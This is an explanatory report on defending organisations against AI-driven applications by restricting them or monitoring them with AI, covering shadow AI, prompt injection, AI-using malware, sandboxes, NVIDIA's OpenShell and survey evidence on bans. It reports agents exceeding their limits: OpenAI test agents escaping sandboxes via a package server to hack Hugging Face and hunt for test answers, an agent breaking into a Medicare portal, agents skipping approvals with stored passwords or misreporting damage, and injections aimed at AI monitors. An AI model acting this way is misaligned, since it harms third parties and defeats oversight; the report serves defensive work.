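# Restricting AI Use or Monitoring AI with AI: How Organisations Defend Systems Full of AI-Driven Applications

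## AI-driven applications in organisations and the two ways to defend against them

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. An AI-driven application is any software whose behaviour depends on such a model, and organisations now run a great deal of it. Some is obvious, such as the chatbot an employee opens in a browser tab, but suppliers also add models without notice to products the organisation bought years ago. Security teams can restrict these applications, or let them run and use other AI systems to monitor them. The better choice for each application depends first on what it can do and how it goes wrong.

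### From chatbots to agents

A public chatbot is a website or app where anyone can type a question and get an answer. For example, an employee in purchasing might paste a supplier's contract into one and ask which clauses look unusual. The chatbot cannot open files or send email on the company's network, so the risk is in the text the employee gives it.

An AI feature built into ordinary software can use the data already there. For example, an email program adds a button that summarises long threads, and an account manager presses it before a call. She installs nothing and may not think of it as using AI, so an organisation can easily leave such features off its list of the AI in use.

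An agent is an AI-driven application in which a model chooses actions in a loop and tools carry them out. Say a developer asks a coding agent to find out why a test fails. The harness, the program that runs the loop, sends the model this request and a list of tools, such as reading a file or running a command. The model replies with a tool to use and what to do with it. The harness runs the tool, adds the output to the text so far and sends everything back to the model, which picks the next action. This repeats until the model replies that it has finished. Desktop agents work the same way, with screenshots and mouse clicks. The tools often act with the employee's privileges, so the agent can reach whatever the employee can. But every action is a request inside the harness before it is carried out, so the harness can serve as an enforcement point, a place where a control can inspect an action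 and stop it.

Some of an agent's tools are provided by a separate program called a tool server. An agent preparing for a sales meeting might use one to fetch the client's record from the customer database. Many tool servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Each server an organisation connects is another program it has to trust. CrowdStrike, a security company that sells monitoring for AI systems, describes a fake MCP server from 2025 that impersonated a legitimate one and secretly forwarded users' emails to an attacker.

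### Five sources of harm

The most obvious source of harm is staff sending confidential data outside the organisation, which requires neither an attacker nor a malfunction. They often do this through unsanctioned AI (also called shadow AI), which is AI used for work without the organisation's approval. CrowdStrike gives the examples of employees uploading internal contracts, customer records and source code to consumer services that have no data agreement with the employer. CrowdStrike has an interest in making this sound alarming, but data can leak this way. Once the data is on another company's servers, the employer has little power to get it back.

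An agent can also exceed what its user authorised. Suppose an employee asks an agent to publish a report by noon, the publishing system requires a manager's approval, and the agent finds a stored password that lets it skip that step. The employee's goal was legitimate and no attacker was involved, but the employee never agreed to skip the approval. Paul Cragg, technology chief at the security firm NormCyber, explains in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* that the system optimises for completing the task and "doesn't reliably understand the boundaries a human employee would take for granted".

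In other cases the agent has the permission it needs but misjudges what its action will affect. For example, it might delete a folder that looks temporary but that another department's monthly accounts depend on. Cragg adds that an agent will sometimes report afterwards that everything went fine, so the user may learn of the damage after everyone else. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a real but less clear-cut example. In early July 2026, a flood of agent activity knocked out the internal service from which OpenAI's sandboxed agents fetched software packages. Those agents were also breaking rules at the time, but the outage itself looks like a side effect, since they relied on the service.

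The fourth source is prompt injection, in which an attacker takes control of an agent through text that it reads. A model receives its user's instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably marks where the instructions stop. An agent that sorts invoices may therefore obey a hidden line in a PDF that tells it to forward the mailbox to a stranger. CrowdStrike has catalogued more than 180 prompt injection techniques. Attackers also use them against defenders, by hiding instructions in phishing emails to mislead the AI systems that sort suspicious mail. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) reports that one such technique, a text that suppresses analysis by AI-based malware scanners, spread from a named instructor in offensive security to unrelated malware within 12 months of its first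 confirmed use by attackers. The same attack can work on an AI monitor, because it has to read hostile text.

The last source is an attacker's own software calling public AI services. Ordinary malware receives instructions from a command-and-control server that the attacker runs, and defenders collect and block the addresses of such servers. Malware that calls a public AI service uses an address that the company's own staff may also contact throughout the day.

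Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025) describes an intrusion that the company's incident responders investigated in July 2025. The attackers had kept a foothold in the victim's network for several months, apparently for espionage. One of their programs held a key to an OpenAI account and looked through that account's list of "assistants", entries that developers normally use to set up a custom AI helper. When an entry's description read "Payload", the program fetched the attached message, decrypted it, ran the command on the victim's machine and posted the encrypted result back for the attackers to collect. The attackers used OpenAI's service only to pass these messages, and no language model was involved. OpenAI disabled the key and the account after Microsoft shared its findings.

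Other malware uses AI services differently, or only imitates them. Akamai's *What We Do in the Shadow (AI)* describes a strain that never contacts a model but gives its command server a web address resembling a chat service's. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026), an analysis for the security group Cisco Talos, describes CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program that asks up to four commercial models to vote on its next step, such as stealing credentials or injecting code, and then follows the majority. Talos could not confirm that anyone has deployed it, and the copy it examined contained only placeholder keys. LAMEHUG, which Ukraine's computer emergency team reported in July 2025, is the earliest known malware in actual use that calls AI models.

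SC Media's *First ‘autonomous AI C2 implant’ uses panel of models to vote* points out that blocking the addresses of AI services is an impractical defence against CLOSEDQUORUM because the services are legitimate. The Talos researchers recommend looking for combinations of signs, such as an unfamiliar Windows program that sends similar requests to several AI providers within a short time. Microsoft likewise offers its customers a query that shows which programs connect to OpenAI and on how many devices. An organisation that has no use for public AI services can still block them all and treat any attempted connection as suspicious, while one whose staff depend on them has to distinguish malicious traffic from legitimate traffic.

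### When developers' own agents broke into other organisations

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The tests had fewer safeguards than its public products. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and could fetch software packages from an internal server. By OpenAI's account, they used that server as a message board, exploited it to reach the internet, and searched other companies' systems for the answers to their test tasks. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

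The main target was Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. From 11 July the agents used previously unknown flaws to run commands there. They ran code on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Tasks that may have had no solution led to much of this activity. OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks mentioned on the message board during the incident were among those 198.

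Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had already raised an alert on 27 June, that responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board, and that on-call staff decided to let the evaluation continue. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated independently on OpenAI's premises with a Redwood Research colleague. It also describes the agents using a message board to coordinate a hack over several days. OpenAI has since quarantined the research model and delayed some training runs.

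In the other case, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced in September that an OpenAI agent had hacked a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The government did not believe at that stage that the agent had reached personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending for its task. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then turned to the Medicare statistics portal.

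OpenAI told the agency in charge by email that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The model used this to read parts of program files and settings, list files and create a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister as calling the impact "relatively minor".

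These incidents do not show that the coding assistant in an ordinary company is about to attack a stranger's servers. The agents involved were a developer's own, some of them under test, and they lacked protections that customers' products carry. The Hugging Face agents had instructions to exploit software, a great deal of computing power and, in many cases, tasks that no model had solved. OpenAI's technical report says that the company's production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. That is the developer's own judgement after the fact, and somebody still has to act on a detection, as the alert of 27 June illustrates.

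Dismissing the risk would also be naive. The Medicare agent broke in while doing a task that any analyst might give an assistant. How often this happens in normal use is unknown. OpenAI found the Medicare case by reviewing "billions" of evaluation and training runs, and ITPro reports, without detail, that OpenAI and Anthropic could be looking into tens of thousands of breaches by their agents. These figures suggest that few runs lead to a breach, but they are imprecise, and training runs are a poor sample of office work. In office work too, a capable agent can treat a refusal as an obstacle to get around, and the risk grows when someone gives it a long, hard task and leaves it unsupervised.

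An ordinary company may also end up in the position of Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August and emailed the agency on 10 September, at an inbox for tips from the public. Developers still decide whether to disclose such breaches, as Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes, though the Australian government has accepted a recommendation to make reporting mandatory. Neither restricting nor monitoring its own AI would have helped the agency, which needed ordinary security work on an ageing public server.

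### Restriction and AI monitoring

Restriction means preventing an AI-driven application, or some of its actions, from running at all. A company can block a chatbot's website or switch off the summary button in its email program. It can also allow an agent but withhold particular powers from it. Cragg, writing in ITPro, advises putting such limits in the systems the agent connects to, because an agent that those systems block from deleting production data cannot delete it, however someone words its instructions. A restriction's strength is that it holds in all circumstances, but for the same reason it stops useful work along with harmful work.

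An AI monitor is a model that judges what another AI system does and allows, blocks or reports it. For example, before a coding agent runs a command, the monitor might read the command alongside the user's request and decide whether the command plausibly serves that request. The auto mode classifier in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works this way. Other monitors read an agent's written reasoning or review its actions afterwards. Monitors are attractive because they can allow a deletion in a scratch folder and block the same deletion in the accounts archive, without anyone having written a rule for either.

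A monitor that judges actions case by case will sometimes be wrong. It may flag or block a harmless action, which is a false positive, or let a harmful one through, which is a false negative. The share of all actions that are harmful, called the base rate, strongly affects how likely an alarm is to be correct.

In this report, "AI monitoring" means using AI to watch another AI system. Security vendors also use the phrase for AI that looks for intruders on ordinary networks. CrowdStrike sells both and distinguishes between them. The network tools learn how a user or computer normally behaves and flag departures, whether or not an AI-driven application is involved. A monitor built into a company's approved coding agent would not have detected SesameOp, which was a separate program with its own key. Finding that kind of intruder is a job for network and device security.

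In practice, organisations combine the two strategies. A company may block consumer chatbots, license one assistant for everybody, bar its agents from making payments and let a monitor judge the rest of what they do. OpenAI's response to the July incident also combines restrictions, in the form of more isolated sandboxes and tighter internet access, with much more computing power for models that read its agents' reasoning. Organisations therefore usually have to decide which actions to rule out in advance and which to leave to a monitor's judgement.

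Both restricting AI and monitoring it with AI can interrupt work as well as protect it, so organisations need to plan for business continuity, which means keeping essential work going through a disruption. If a payroll department relies on an agent to check timesheets, the checks may stop if the organisation suddenly bans the agent, if a monitor goes offline and takes the agent down with it, or if the developer pauses or withdraws the underlying model. Staff still have to be paid on time, so someone needs to know how to check the timesheets by hand.

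## How organisations restrict AI use

Restrictions range from a sentence in the staff handbook to a permission that lets an agent read only one folder. Broad restrictions are quick to set up but stop a lot of harmless work, while narrow ones let most work continue but require someone to specify what each task needs.

The same request can illustrate all of these restrictions. An employee in customer support asks an agent to summarise a customer's file and email the summary to a colleague. The agent's harness runs on her laptop and the model runs on an AI company's servers, so the harness has to read the file, send its text to the model and email the summary that comes back. A restriction can stop any of these three steps or stop the agent from starting.

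### Written bans

A written ban prohibits staff from using AI, or from using any AI tool that isn't on an approved list. It doesn't involve checking what staff do, so it works only to the extent that they comply. An employee who ignores the ban can still have an AI agent write a summary for her, and her employer may never find out. Colleagues who comply stop using AI even for text that is already public.

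A ban also needs continuing upkeep. Kaspersky, a security company that sells some of the tools for enforcing such policies, advises employers to document the ban formally, train staff and respond to violations in stages, from an automated warning with a short course to disciplinary action. Kaspersky considers a complete ban difficult and expensive to enforce, but accepts that some highly regulated industries, and departments with extremely sensitive data, may have no other option.

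In the best-known early example, Samsung banned generative AI tools on company-owned devices in 2023 after engineers pasted source code into ChatGPT. Later that year it introduced its own model, Gauss, for work such as drafting emails and writing code.

### Blocking AI services by destination

A network filter restricts access without relying on the employee to comply. Before a laptop connects to a website, it has to look up the numerical address for the site's domain name, and the company's lookup server can withhold the address if the name is on a block list. Many companies also send web traffic through a proxy, a server that fetches pages on the laptop's behalf. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can inspect the full web address and the text the employee sends, whereas a name filter can check only which site the employee wants.

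With either filter in place, the request fails at the second step: the harness reads the customer's file but can't reach the model, so the text stays inside the company. Every other use of the blocked service fails too, including a question about spreadsheet formulas. The company has to keep adding to the block list, because Kaspersky's advice to block "all popular AI tools" leaves less popular ones reachable. It also has to make exceptions for staff with a good reason to use a blocked service.

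The filter also applies only to traffic that passes through it. An employee can photograph her screen with her own phone and send the picture to a chatbot over the mobile network. Kaspersky's list of measures therefore includes a ban on using personal devices for work, and even video analytics to detect staff photographing their screens.

Blocking by destination works poorly for AI built into approved software. The summary button in an email program may send its request to the same domains that deliver the mail, so a company that blocks those domains loses its email. The supplier may then pass the text to another company's model, but the customer's filter can't inspect traffic between two outside servers.

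A model that runs on the laptop sends no traffic for the filter to inspect. The employee downloads the model once, perhaps at home, and it then works without a network connection. Customer data can stay on the laptop, which removes the most obvious route for a leak, but an agent built on such a model can still delete the wrong folder.

A firewall that blocks the numerical address of an AI service may also cut off unrelated sites, such as a supplier's ordering page, because many websites rent capacity on the same large delivery networks, where one address can serve a great many sites. Filtering by domain name is more precise, but newer encryption methods can hide the name from the filter. Some AI services also share a domain name with other services, as when a search engine shows a model's answers on the same site as its ordinary results.

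### Restricting accounts and data

A company that has licensed a chatbot can't block the chatbot's website, but it can keep staff off their personal accounts. Where the service supports this, the company's proxy labels each request with the organisation whose accounts may sign in, and the service rejects all others. An employee who signs in through her employer can use the chatbot, and any customer file she uploads goes to a supplier that has a contract with the company. The control also blocks a contractor who signs in through his own firm, even for harmless work. The IT department has to maintain the settings for each supplier separately, and the control doesn't restrict what staff send from the permitted account.

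Data-loss prevention software compares outgoing text with patterns, such as the format of a card number, or with labels that mark a document as confidential, and blocks whatever matches. Kaspersky recommends configuring it specifically for AI services, so that it also stops staff from pasting in large blocks of text. If the customer's file contains an account number, the software blocks the upload and the model cannot summarise the file. It would also block a product list whose order codes resemble card numbers, and it could miss a customer's description of an illness if the text contains no recognisable identifier. Someone has to adjust the patterns and labels as the company produces new kinds of documents.

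A less restrictive option is to use a specialised AI proxy, which removes sensitive details such as names and customer numbers from a query before forwarding the rest. The agent would then return a summary without the customer's name, and the employee would fill it in.

Kaspersky's sample policy combines such a proxy with rules that depend on both the data and the tool. Staff may put advertising copy into a public chatbot. They may send source code to an outside service only through the company's proxy, in situations a manager has approved. They may enter financial and medical records only into AI on the company's premises or in a trusted cloud, with the security chief's approval. Such a policy permits far more work than a ban, as long as staff can tell which category a document belongs to.

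### Controlling the software on company devices

A company can keep an approved-software list, or allowlist, of the programs that may run on its laptops. The operating system checks each program's digital signature or fingerprint before starting it and blocks any agent that isn't on the list. It also blocks unlisted programs for running a model locally, which network filters can't do.

An allowlist blocks every unlisted program, including harmless ones such as a file converter, as well as unapproved AI applications. The IT department has to review new software and keep up with new versions, and developers are especially hard to accommodate because they run programs they have just written. Chatbot websites still work, since they open in an approved browser. The list also doesn't limit what an approved agent does. Finding agents that staff have already installed is a separate task.

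AI browsers have prompted unusually firm advice to block a whole class of software. Products such as Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas have a built-in agent that can act on the pages a user visits. In late 2025 three analysts at the advisory firm Gartner wrote that security chiefs "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future", as TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers — for Now* reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists the analysts' reasons, which include prompt injection, expensive mistaken purchases, passwords lost to phishing sites and the risk that employees will have the browser complete their security training for them.

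Security Boulevard's opinion piece *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025) calls the caution understandable, given the browsers' default settings, but considers a blanket ban futile because the technology is already everywhere in large companies. This objection is weak when the AI browser is a separate program, since a company can leave it off its approved list, but much stronger when a supplier adds an agent to the browser that everyone already uses.

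The practical way to restrict AI inside approved software is for an administrator to turn the feature off, if the supplier provides a setting for this. Nothing needs inspecting afterwards. The employee's email program no longer offers to summarise the file, though a separate agent could still do it. Staff also lose harmless uses, such as summarising a public web page. Administrators have to check updates for new features, because a setting that disables a summary button may not cover a writing assistant added later.

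In February 2026, the European Parliament disabled writing assistants, summarisers, virtual assistants and web page summaries on the tablets and smartphones it issues to members and staff, according to The Next Web's *The European Parliament pulls back AI from its own devices* (2026). Email and calendar apps kept working. The IT department had concluded that it could not guarantee the safety of features that send data off the device. According to an internal email quoted by Politico and requoted in beSpacific's *EU Parliament blocks AI tools over cyber, privacy fears*, some features "use cloud services to carry out tasks that could be handled locally".

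Reports differ on how far the measure extends. Computing's *European Parliament switches off AI features over data fears* says it covers laptops and is temporary. The Parliament declined to name the device makers or operating systems involved. It advised members to check the AI settings on their personal phones and to keep work emails away from AI tools that scan content, because work material ends up on those phones too.

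### Limiting what an agent can reach

A company can approve an agent and still limit which systems it connects to. With an outbound allowlist, the firewall blocks every connection from the agent except those to listed destinations. Aaron Beardslee, who manages threat research at the security company Securonix, says in IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI* that his agents communicate only on "very specific ports to a very specific target".

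For the customer file, the company would list the model's address and the mail server, and the request would succeed. If the file contained a hidden instruction to upload it to an attacker's website, the firewall would stop the upload. But it would not stop the agent from emailing the file to the attacker, because the firewall can check only the connection's destination, which is the company's own mail server.

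The allowlist also blocks harmless research on any website that nobody thought to add. Adding destinations is easier than removing them, because staff complain when something fails but nobody complains about outdated entries. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide by the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from four other countries, warns that incomplete or outdated allowlists can give agents access beyond their intended privileges. Even a justified entry can become a way out, as the package server did for OpenAI's agents in July.

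A sandbox restricts an agent's access to files, programs and network connections, so the agent can damage only what is inside the sandbox as long as the isolation holds. Meghan Hollis, an analyst at Gartner, told IT Brew that companies can build one from ordinary firewall rules and a separate network segment, without buying a dedicated product. She advises checking for open ports and backdoors that would let the agent out.

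In a strict sandbox with no mail access, the employee copies the customer's file in, the agent writes the summary, and she reads it and sends the email herself. The agent has to reach its model, so even this sandbox needs either one outside connection or a model running inside it. The isolation also prevents some useful work, because an agent with only a copy of the customer's record cannot correct an error in the original. Staff have to move files in and out, and administrators have to patch the sandbox.

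Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task needs. Beardslee recommends enforcing this through the permissions of the user account the agent runs under. For this request, the account could read only one customer's file, without being able to change it, and send mail only to colleagues. These permissions are enough for the agent to write the employee's summary and send it to her colleague. The agent can still leave out the customer's main complaint or choose the wrong colleague, because its permissions allow both mistakes.

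Least privilege is hard to maintain. If the next request also requires last year's invoices, the agent fails until someone widens its access, and an administrator tired of such requests may grant it access to everything. The Australian Signals Directorate guide mentions a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. It also describes a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and has broad permission to change files. When a malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, the agent does both because its permissions allow it.

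When permissions are checked also matters. In another of the guide's invented cases, an agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up account details. The organisation connects a scheduling tool from another supplier, gives it broad access when the system starts and never checks again. An attacker who takes over the scheduling tool can use the agent's stored permissions to reach account management, and from there the agents that handle billing and refunds. The guide recommends preventing this by checking permissions at every request and issuing credentials that expire when the job ends. Both measures add work for the systems that issue and check permissions, and a fault in those systems can stop every agent at once.

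### What national agencies advise

CISA (2026), the US cyber-security agency, announced the joint guide on 1 May. It wrote the guide with the US National Security Agency and the national cyber-security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Taken literally, this probably rules out the request about the customer's file, however narrow the agent's permissions, because customer files tend to contain sensitive data. The agencies also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since dropping a low-value process may be safer than automating it.

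For the tasks that remain, the guide recommends lists of approved tools, isolation, and human approval for actions where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as system resets, outbound network access and the deletion of critical records. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Agents should also be unable to change their own privileges or write to the logs that record their behaviour. If a situation is uncertain, the agent should stop and refer it to a person.

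The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) returned to the subject in an August notice, after a reported incident described in GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions*. An agent had removed another customer from a waiting list to achieve what its user wanted. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not reverse it. The notice advised individuals, too, to keep agents to low-risk tasks and to review what they do. Least privilege would help in such a case only if the waiting-list system can distinguish between changing the user's own place and changing somebody else's.

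The agencies want organisations to prioritise containment and reversibility over efficiency until standards mature. They don't estimate how much useful work this would prevent or measure how much each precaution reduces harm. They concede that gaps in current evaluation methods make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. The guide is therefore better evidence of what experienced defenders worry about than of which restrictions work best.

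### OpenShell and enforcement outside the model

An agent's model may fail to follow an instruction in its prompt, such as "do not change customer records". OpenShell, free software from the chip maker NVIDIA, enforces such limits in a separate program. NVIDIA first announced it on 16 March (AI News, 2026). On 28 September, NVIDIA made it part of a larger Open Agent Safety Platform, partly in response to reports of agents escaping their test environments.

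OpenShell places each agent in a sandbox and denies access by default. According to NVIDIA, the operating system's kernel, its innermost layer, controls file and network access for the agent and any program it writes and launches. Outgoing requests pass through a supervisor that runs outside the agent and checks them against the organisation's policy. The supervisor can allow a read and block a write through the same interface. It also keeps the real passwords and adds one to a request only after the checks succeed, so the agent has no real password to leak or reuse.

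For the customer's file, an administrator could write a policy that lets the agent read the customer database and send through the mail service. The agent could then send the summary to the colleague but could not edit the record. If the policy left out the mail service, the agent would stop at the third step and have to request further permission. Salesforce has connected OpenShell to the messaging service Slack so that a person can approve or reject such requests, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents*.

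Ali Golshan, a senior director at NVIDIA, says in IT Brew's *Can new tools help organizations lock down “rogue” AI agents?* that the aim is to "draw a deterministic line" that an agent cannot reason its way past. NVIDIA (2026) compares this with web browsers, which became safer when they isolated each page and stopped trusting its code. The comparison is fair for containment, but a useful agent often needs access that a browser seldom has to give a web page, such as permission to edit the company's accounts. The Indian Express' *Amid calls for ‘pacing,’ a new Nvidia safety tool* (2026) points out that NVIDIA's platform confines an agent but does not prevent the model's mistakes.

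NVIDIA has tested OpenShell against agents that tried to gain write access to a protected code repository. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* reports twelve sessions totalling nine hours. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions about proposed policies and wrongly approved one that would have allowed write access. OpenShell rejected that policy before it took effect, and no agent wrote to the repository. This is encouraging because a fixed check caught the AI reviewer's mistake. But NVIDIA ran the test itself, the test was short and covered only one kind of target, and the published results don't show how much legitimate work the same policies would have blocked.

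An optional second layer, Sentry, runs on separate NVIDIA hardware, and NVIDIA designed it to sit between the agent and its model. NVIDIA claims that Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of an attempt to cross the agent's software boundary. Sentry needs supported hardware (Help Net Security, *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon*, 2026), so NVIDIA has a commercial reason to recommend it. OpenShell can run without Sentry, and developers can extend the software to other makers' chips.

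NVIDIA says that more than 100 organisations are working with the platform. They include firms in heavily regulated sectors, such as the bank JPMorganChase. Their involvement varies. Biometric Update reports that SpaceXAI uses the platform, while SAP is still embedding OpenShell in its products and Scale AI is working towards an integration.

Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs the privacy company Cloaked, told IT Brew that NVIDIA's approach is necessary, but that integrating such tools will take "a lot more work" and there will be no "one-click solution". In March the analyst Ashley (2026), in *OpenShell Redraws the Agent Control Plane*, had already asked whether companies want such heavy infrastructure.

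Routine updates add to the work. Agent Security Index's *NVIDIA OpenShell* lists two releases a week apart. After the first, the component that manages the sandboxes won't start unless the organisation has configured authentication. The second changes the format of the audit logs, which can break tools that read the old format. Bhatnagar recommends that a small team first try agents in a sandbox and learn what data employees share with them, because the IT department needs this information to write sensible policies.

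## What happens to work and risk when AI is blocked

The national agencies that recommend restrictions have not measured how much harm the restrictions prevent. Some critics argue that a ban prevents very little, because staff keep using AI where their employer can't observe them. DNV, which sells security services, says in *The Shadow AI Catch-22* that bans "have not stopped adoption, only driven it out of sight". If so, an organisation that bans AI gives up benefits while still facing most of the risk.

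DNV's evidence is a 2025 study by MIT's Project NANDA. Lichtenberg (2025) reported in Fortune that workers at more than 90% of companies were using personal chatbot accounts for daily tasks, while only 40% of companies had an official subscription. But companies without a subscription haven't necessarily banned chatbots, since they may allow staff to use free ones or may never have considered the question. The 90% figure also doesn't measure how many people in each company use a chatbot.

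DNV also cites the Samsung leak, but Bello and Hastings explain in *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (2026) that Samsung still allowed ChatGPT at the time. The leak is therefore a better argument against allowing AI use carelessly than against banning it.

### What staff report in surveys

Section, a company that sells AI courses, published a more relevant comparison in *Why shadow AI is probably happening in your company*. It reports that 43% of knowledge workers use AI regularly at companies that ban it, compared with 64% at companies with no stated policy.

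Other surveys are often cited in this debate, but they don't compare companies with and without a ban. The largest is the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025). *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) quotes its finding that many employees break their employer's AI policy. HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* covers a Lenovo survey about AI use that the IT department doesn't oversee. Software AG asked staff what they would do under a ban, according to APMdigest's *Half of Employees Use Shadow AI*. Fortune (2026) reports a survey by SAP's subsidiary WalkMe about staff who avoid the AI their employer provides.

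| Sponsor | Respondents | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section, which sells AI courses | Knowledge workers, number not given | Online by April 2025 | 43% use AI regularly under a ban, 64% where the company has no policy |
| University of Melbourne and KPMG, a consultancy | 48,000 people in 47 countries | November 2024 to January 2025 | 44% of employees have used AI in ways that contravene policies |
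| Software AG, which sells business software | 6,000 knowledge workers in the US, UK and Germany | 13 to 25 September 2024 | 46% would refuse to give up personal AI tools under a complete ban |
| Lenovo, which sells computers and IT services | 6,000 full-time employees in 12 countries, at organisations with at least 1,000 workers | December 2025 and January 2026 | Between a fifth and a third use AI without IT oversight |
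| WalkMe, which sells software that guides staff through business applications | 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries | Published April 2026 | 54% bypassed company AI tools in the past 30 days and did the work by hand |

In Section's figures, "regularly" ranges from daily to less than once a week. Nearly 6% of workers under a ban use AI daily, another 17% at least once a week, and the remaining 20% or so less often. At companies without a policy, at least 33% use it weekly. Both regular and weekly use are roughly a third lower under a ban, as one would expect if only some staff obey it. This does not support Section's conclusion that "banning it doesn't work", unless a ban counts as working only when it stops everybody.

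However, the ban may not cause the gap. Section finds a lot of unsanctioned AI use in healthcare and finance, where it attributes the bans to data sensitivity, and in retail, where fewer people work at desks. If staff in banning companies have fewer tasks that suit a chatbot, they would use AI less even without a ban. A company may also impose a ban after discovering that its staff use AI heavily, which could bias the comparison in the opposite direction.

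Staff under a ban also have a reason to hide their AI use, even in a survey. Canale and Soulis report that 61% of employees in the University of Melbourne and KPMG study had avoided revealing their use of AI. If a third of the AI users in Section's banning companies denied using it, and everyone at the other companies answered honestly, the true share under a ban would be about 64% and the gap would disappear. Less concealment would shrink the gap without closing it.

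Section's post says that 11% of companies ban AI, but it doesn't give the number of respondents or the wording of the question. If 1,000 people had answered and 11% of them worked under a ban, the 43% would be based on 110 people, and chance alone could move it by about nine percentage points in either direction. The figures are also old for this subject. Section's *The AI Proficiency Report* (2026) found in June that 67% of American knowledge workers used AI at least weekly, up from 55% in October 2025. It doesn't repeat the comparison between companies with and without bans.

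The 44% in the University of Melbourne and KPMG study measures something different. Respondents reported whether they had "used AI in ways that contravene policies and guidelines", as the University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025) word it in their summary for Australia. An employee whose company provides a chatbot but prohibits uploading customer records would count if she uploaded one. TechInformed gives uploading sensitive information to public AI tools as an example of such a breach. The study put the question only to workers, who made up just over 32,000 of its 48,000 participants, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page. The result is a warning for any company that relies on written rules, even permissive ones.

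Lenovo's result is even weaker evidence about bans. In the same survey, 22% of AI users said that their employer provided no AI tools for work, so some of the use outside IT oversight may not break any rule. Software AG did ask about a ban, but it was hypothetical, and respondents risked nothing by saying they would defy it. Some of the 46% who said so would presumably comply if their employer threatened disciplinary action.

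WalkMe's survey suggests that not all staff will find a way to use AI if it is banned. More than half of its respondents had recently avoided an AI tool that their employer wanted them to use. In the January edition of Section's *The AI Proficiency Report* (2026), 40% of the 5,000 knowledge workers surveyed said they would be fine never using AI again. A ban is unlikely to drive these people to use AI through a personal account.

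An exact count of users would not show whether a ban reduces risk, because each use may become more dangerous. Among the AI users that Section found at companies with a ban or no policy, only 23% had a paid tool. The rest used free versions, which give the employer fewer privacy and security controls. When an employee uploads a file from her own phone, her employer has no log to check after a leak. On Section's figures, a ban reduces the number of users by a third, so the average user would have to become about one and a half times as risky to cancel the benefit. That could happen if a ban mostly deters careful people while reckless ones carry on, but none of these surveys measured whether it does.

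### A model in which bans cannot reduce risk

Canale and Soulis, who built a program for finding unapproved agents on Windows computers, write that prohibition alone does not solve the problem. They support this by quoting Bello and Hastings, in whose model a company that bans AI faces nearly as much risk as one that does nothing. That result follows from how Bello and Hastings set up their equations and is not a measurement.

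Their model covers employees who use personal AI accounts for work and ranks companies on a ladder of five levels. It starts with seven kinds of technical control, such as data-loss prevention, web filtering and identity management, and calculates the share of them that a company has in place. It then uses that share to calculate a "gap", the part of the protection recommended in published risk frameworks that the company can't enforce:

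gap = 0.77 × (1 − 0.9 × share of controls in place)

The 0.77 comes mainly from assuming that companies can enforce only a quarter of the frameworks' protections when employees own the accounts. The 0.9 means that all seven controls together still leave a tenth of the original gap.

Level 1 of the ladder is "Prohibition", which Bello and Hastings define as a written ban with no technical controls. A company at this level has none of the seven controls, so its gap stays at 0.77. The gap falls to about 0.47 at level 3, where a company has three of the controls, and to 0.08 at level 5, where it has all seven. The equation has no term for how many employees obey the ban, so a company at level 1 would still have a modelled gap of 0.77 if every employee stopped using personal AI accounts.

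The definition also excludes most of the restrictions that companies use in practice. A company that enforces its ban with a web filter has one of the seven controls, which reduces the gap to about 0.67. The gap would be the same whether the filter blocked every AI service or only three, because the model counts kinds of control and not what each one stops.

Bello and Hastings acknowledge these limits, calling the model directional rather than empirical and saying that they chose its parameters themselves. They varied the assumed quarter between 0.15 and 0.40 and found that risk always fell from one level to the next, but they explain that the model's structure guarantees this. They propose replacing the assumptions with results from a laboratory test in which scripted employees would use AI under different controls while researchers record what leaks. Until somebody runs such a test, the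 argument about bans that the model sets out remains untested.

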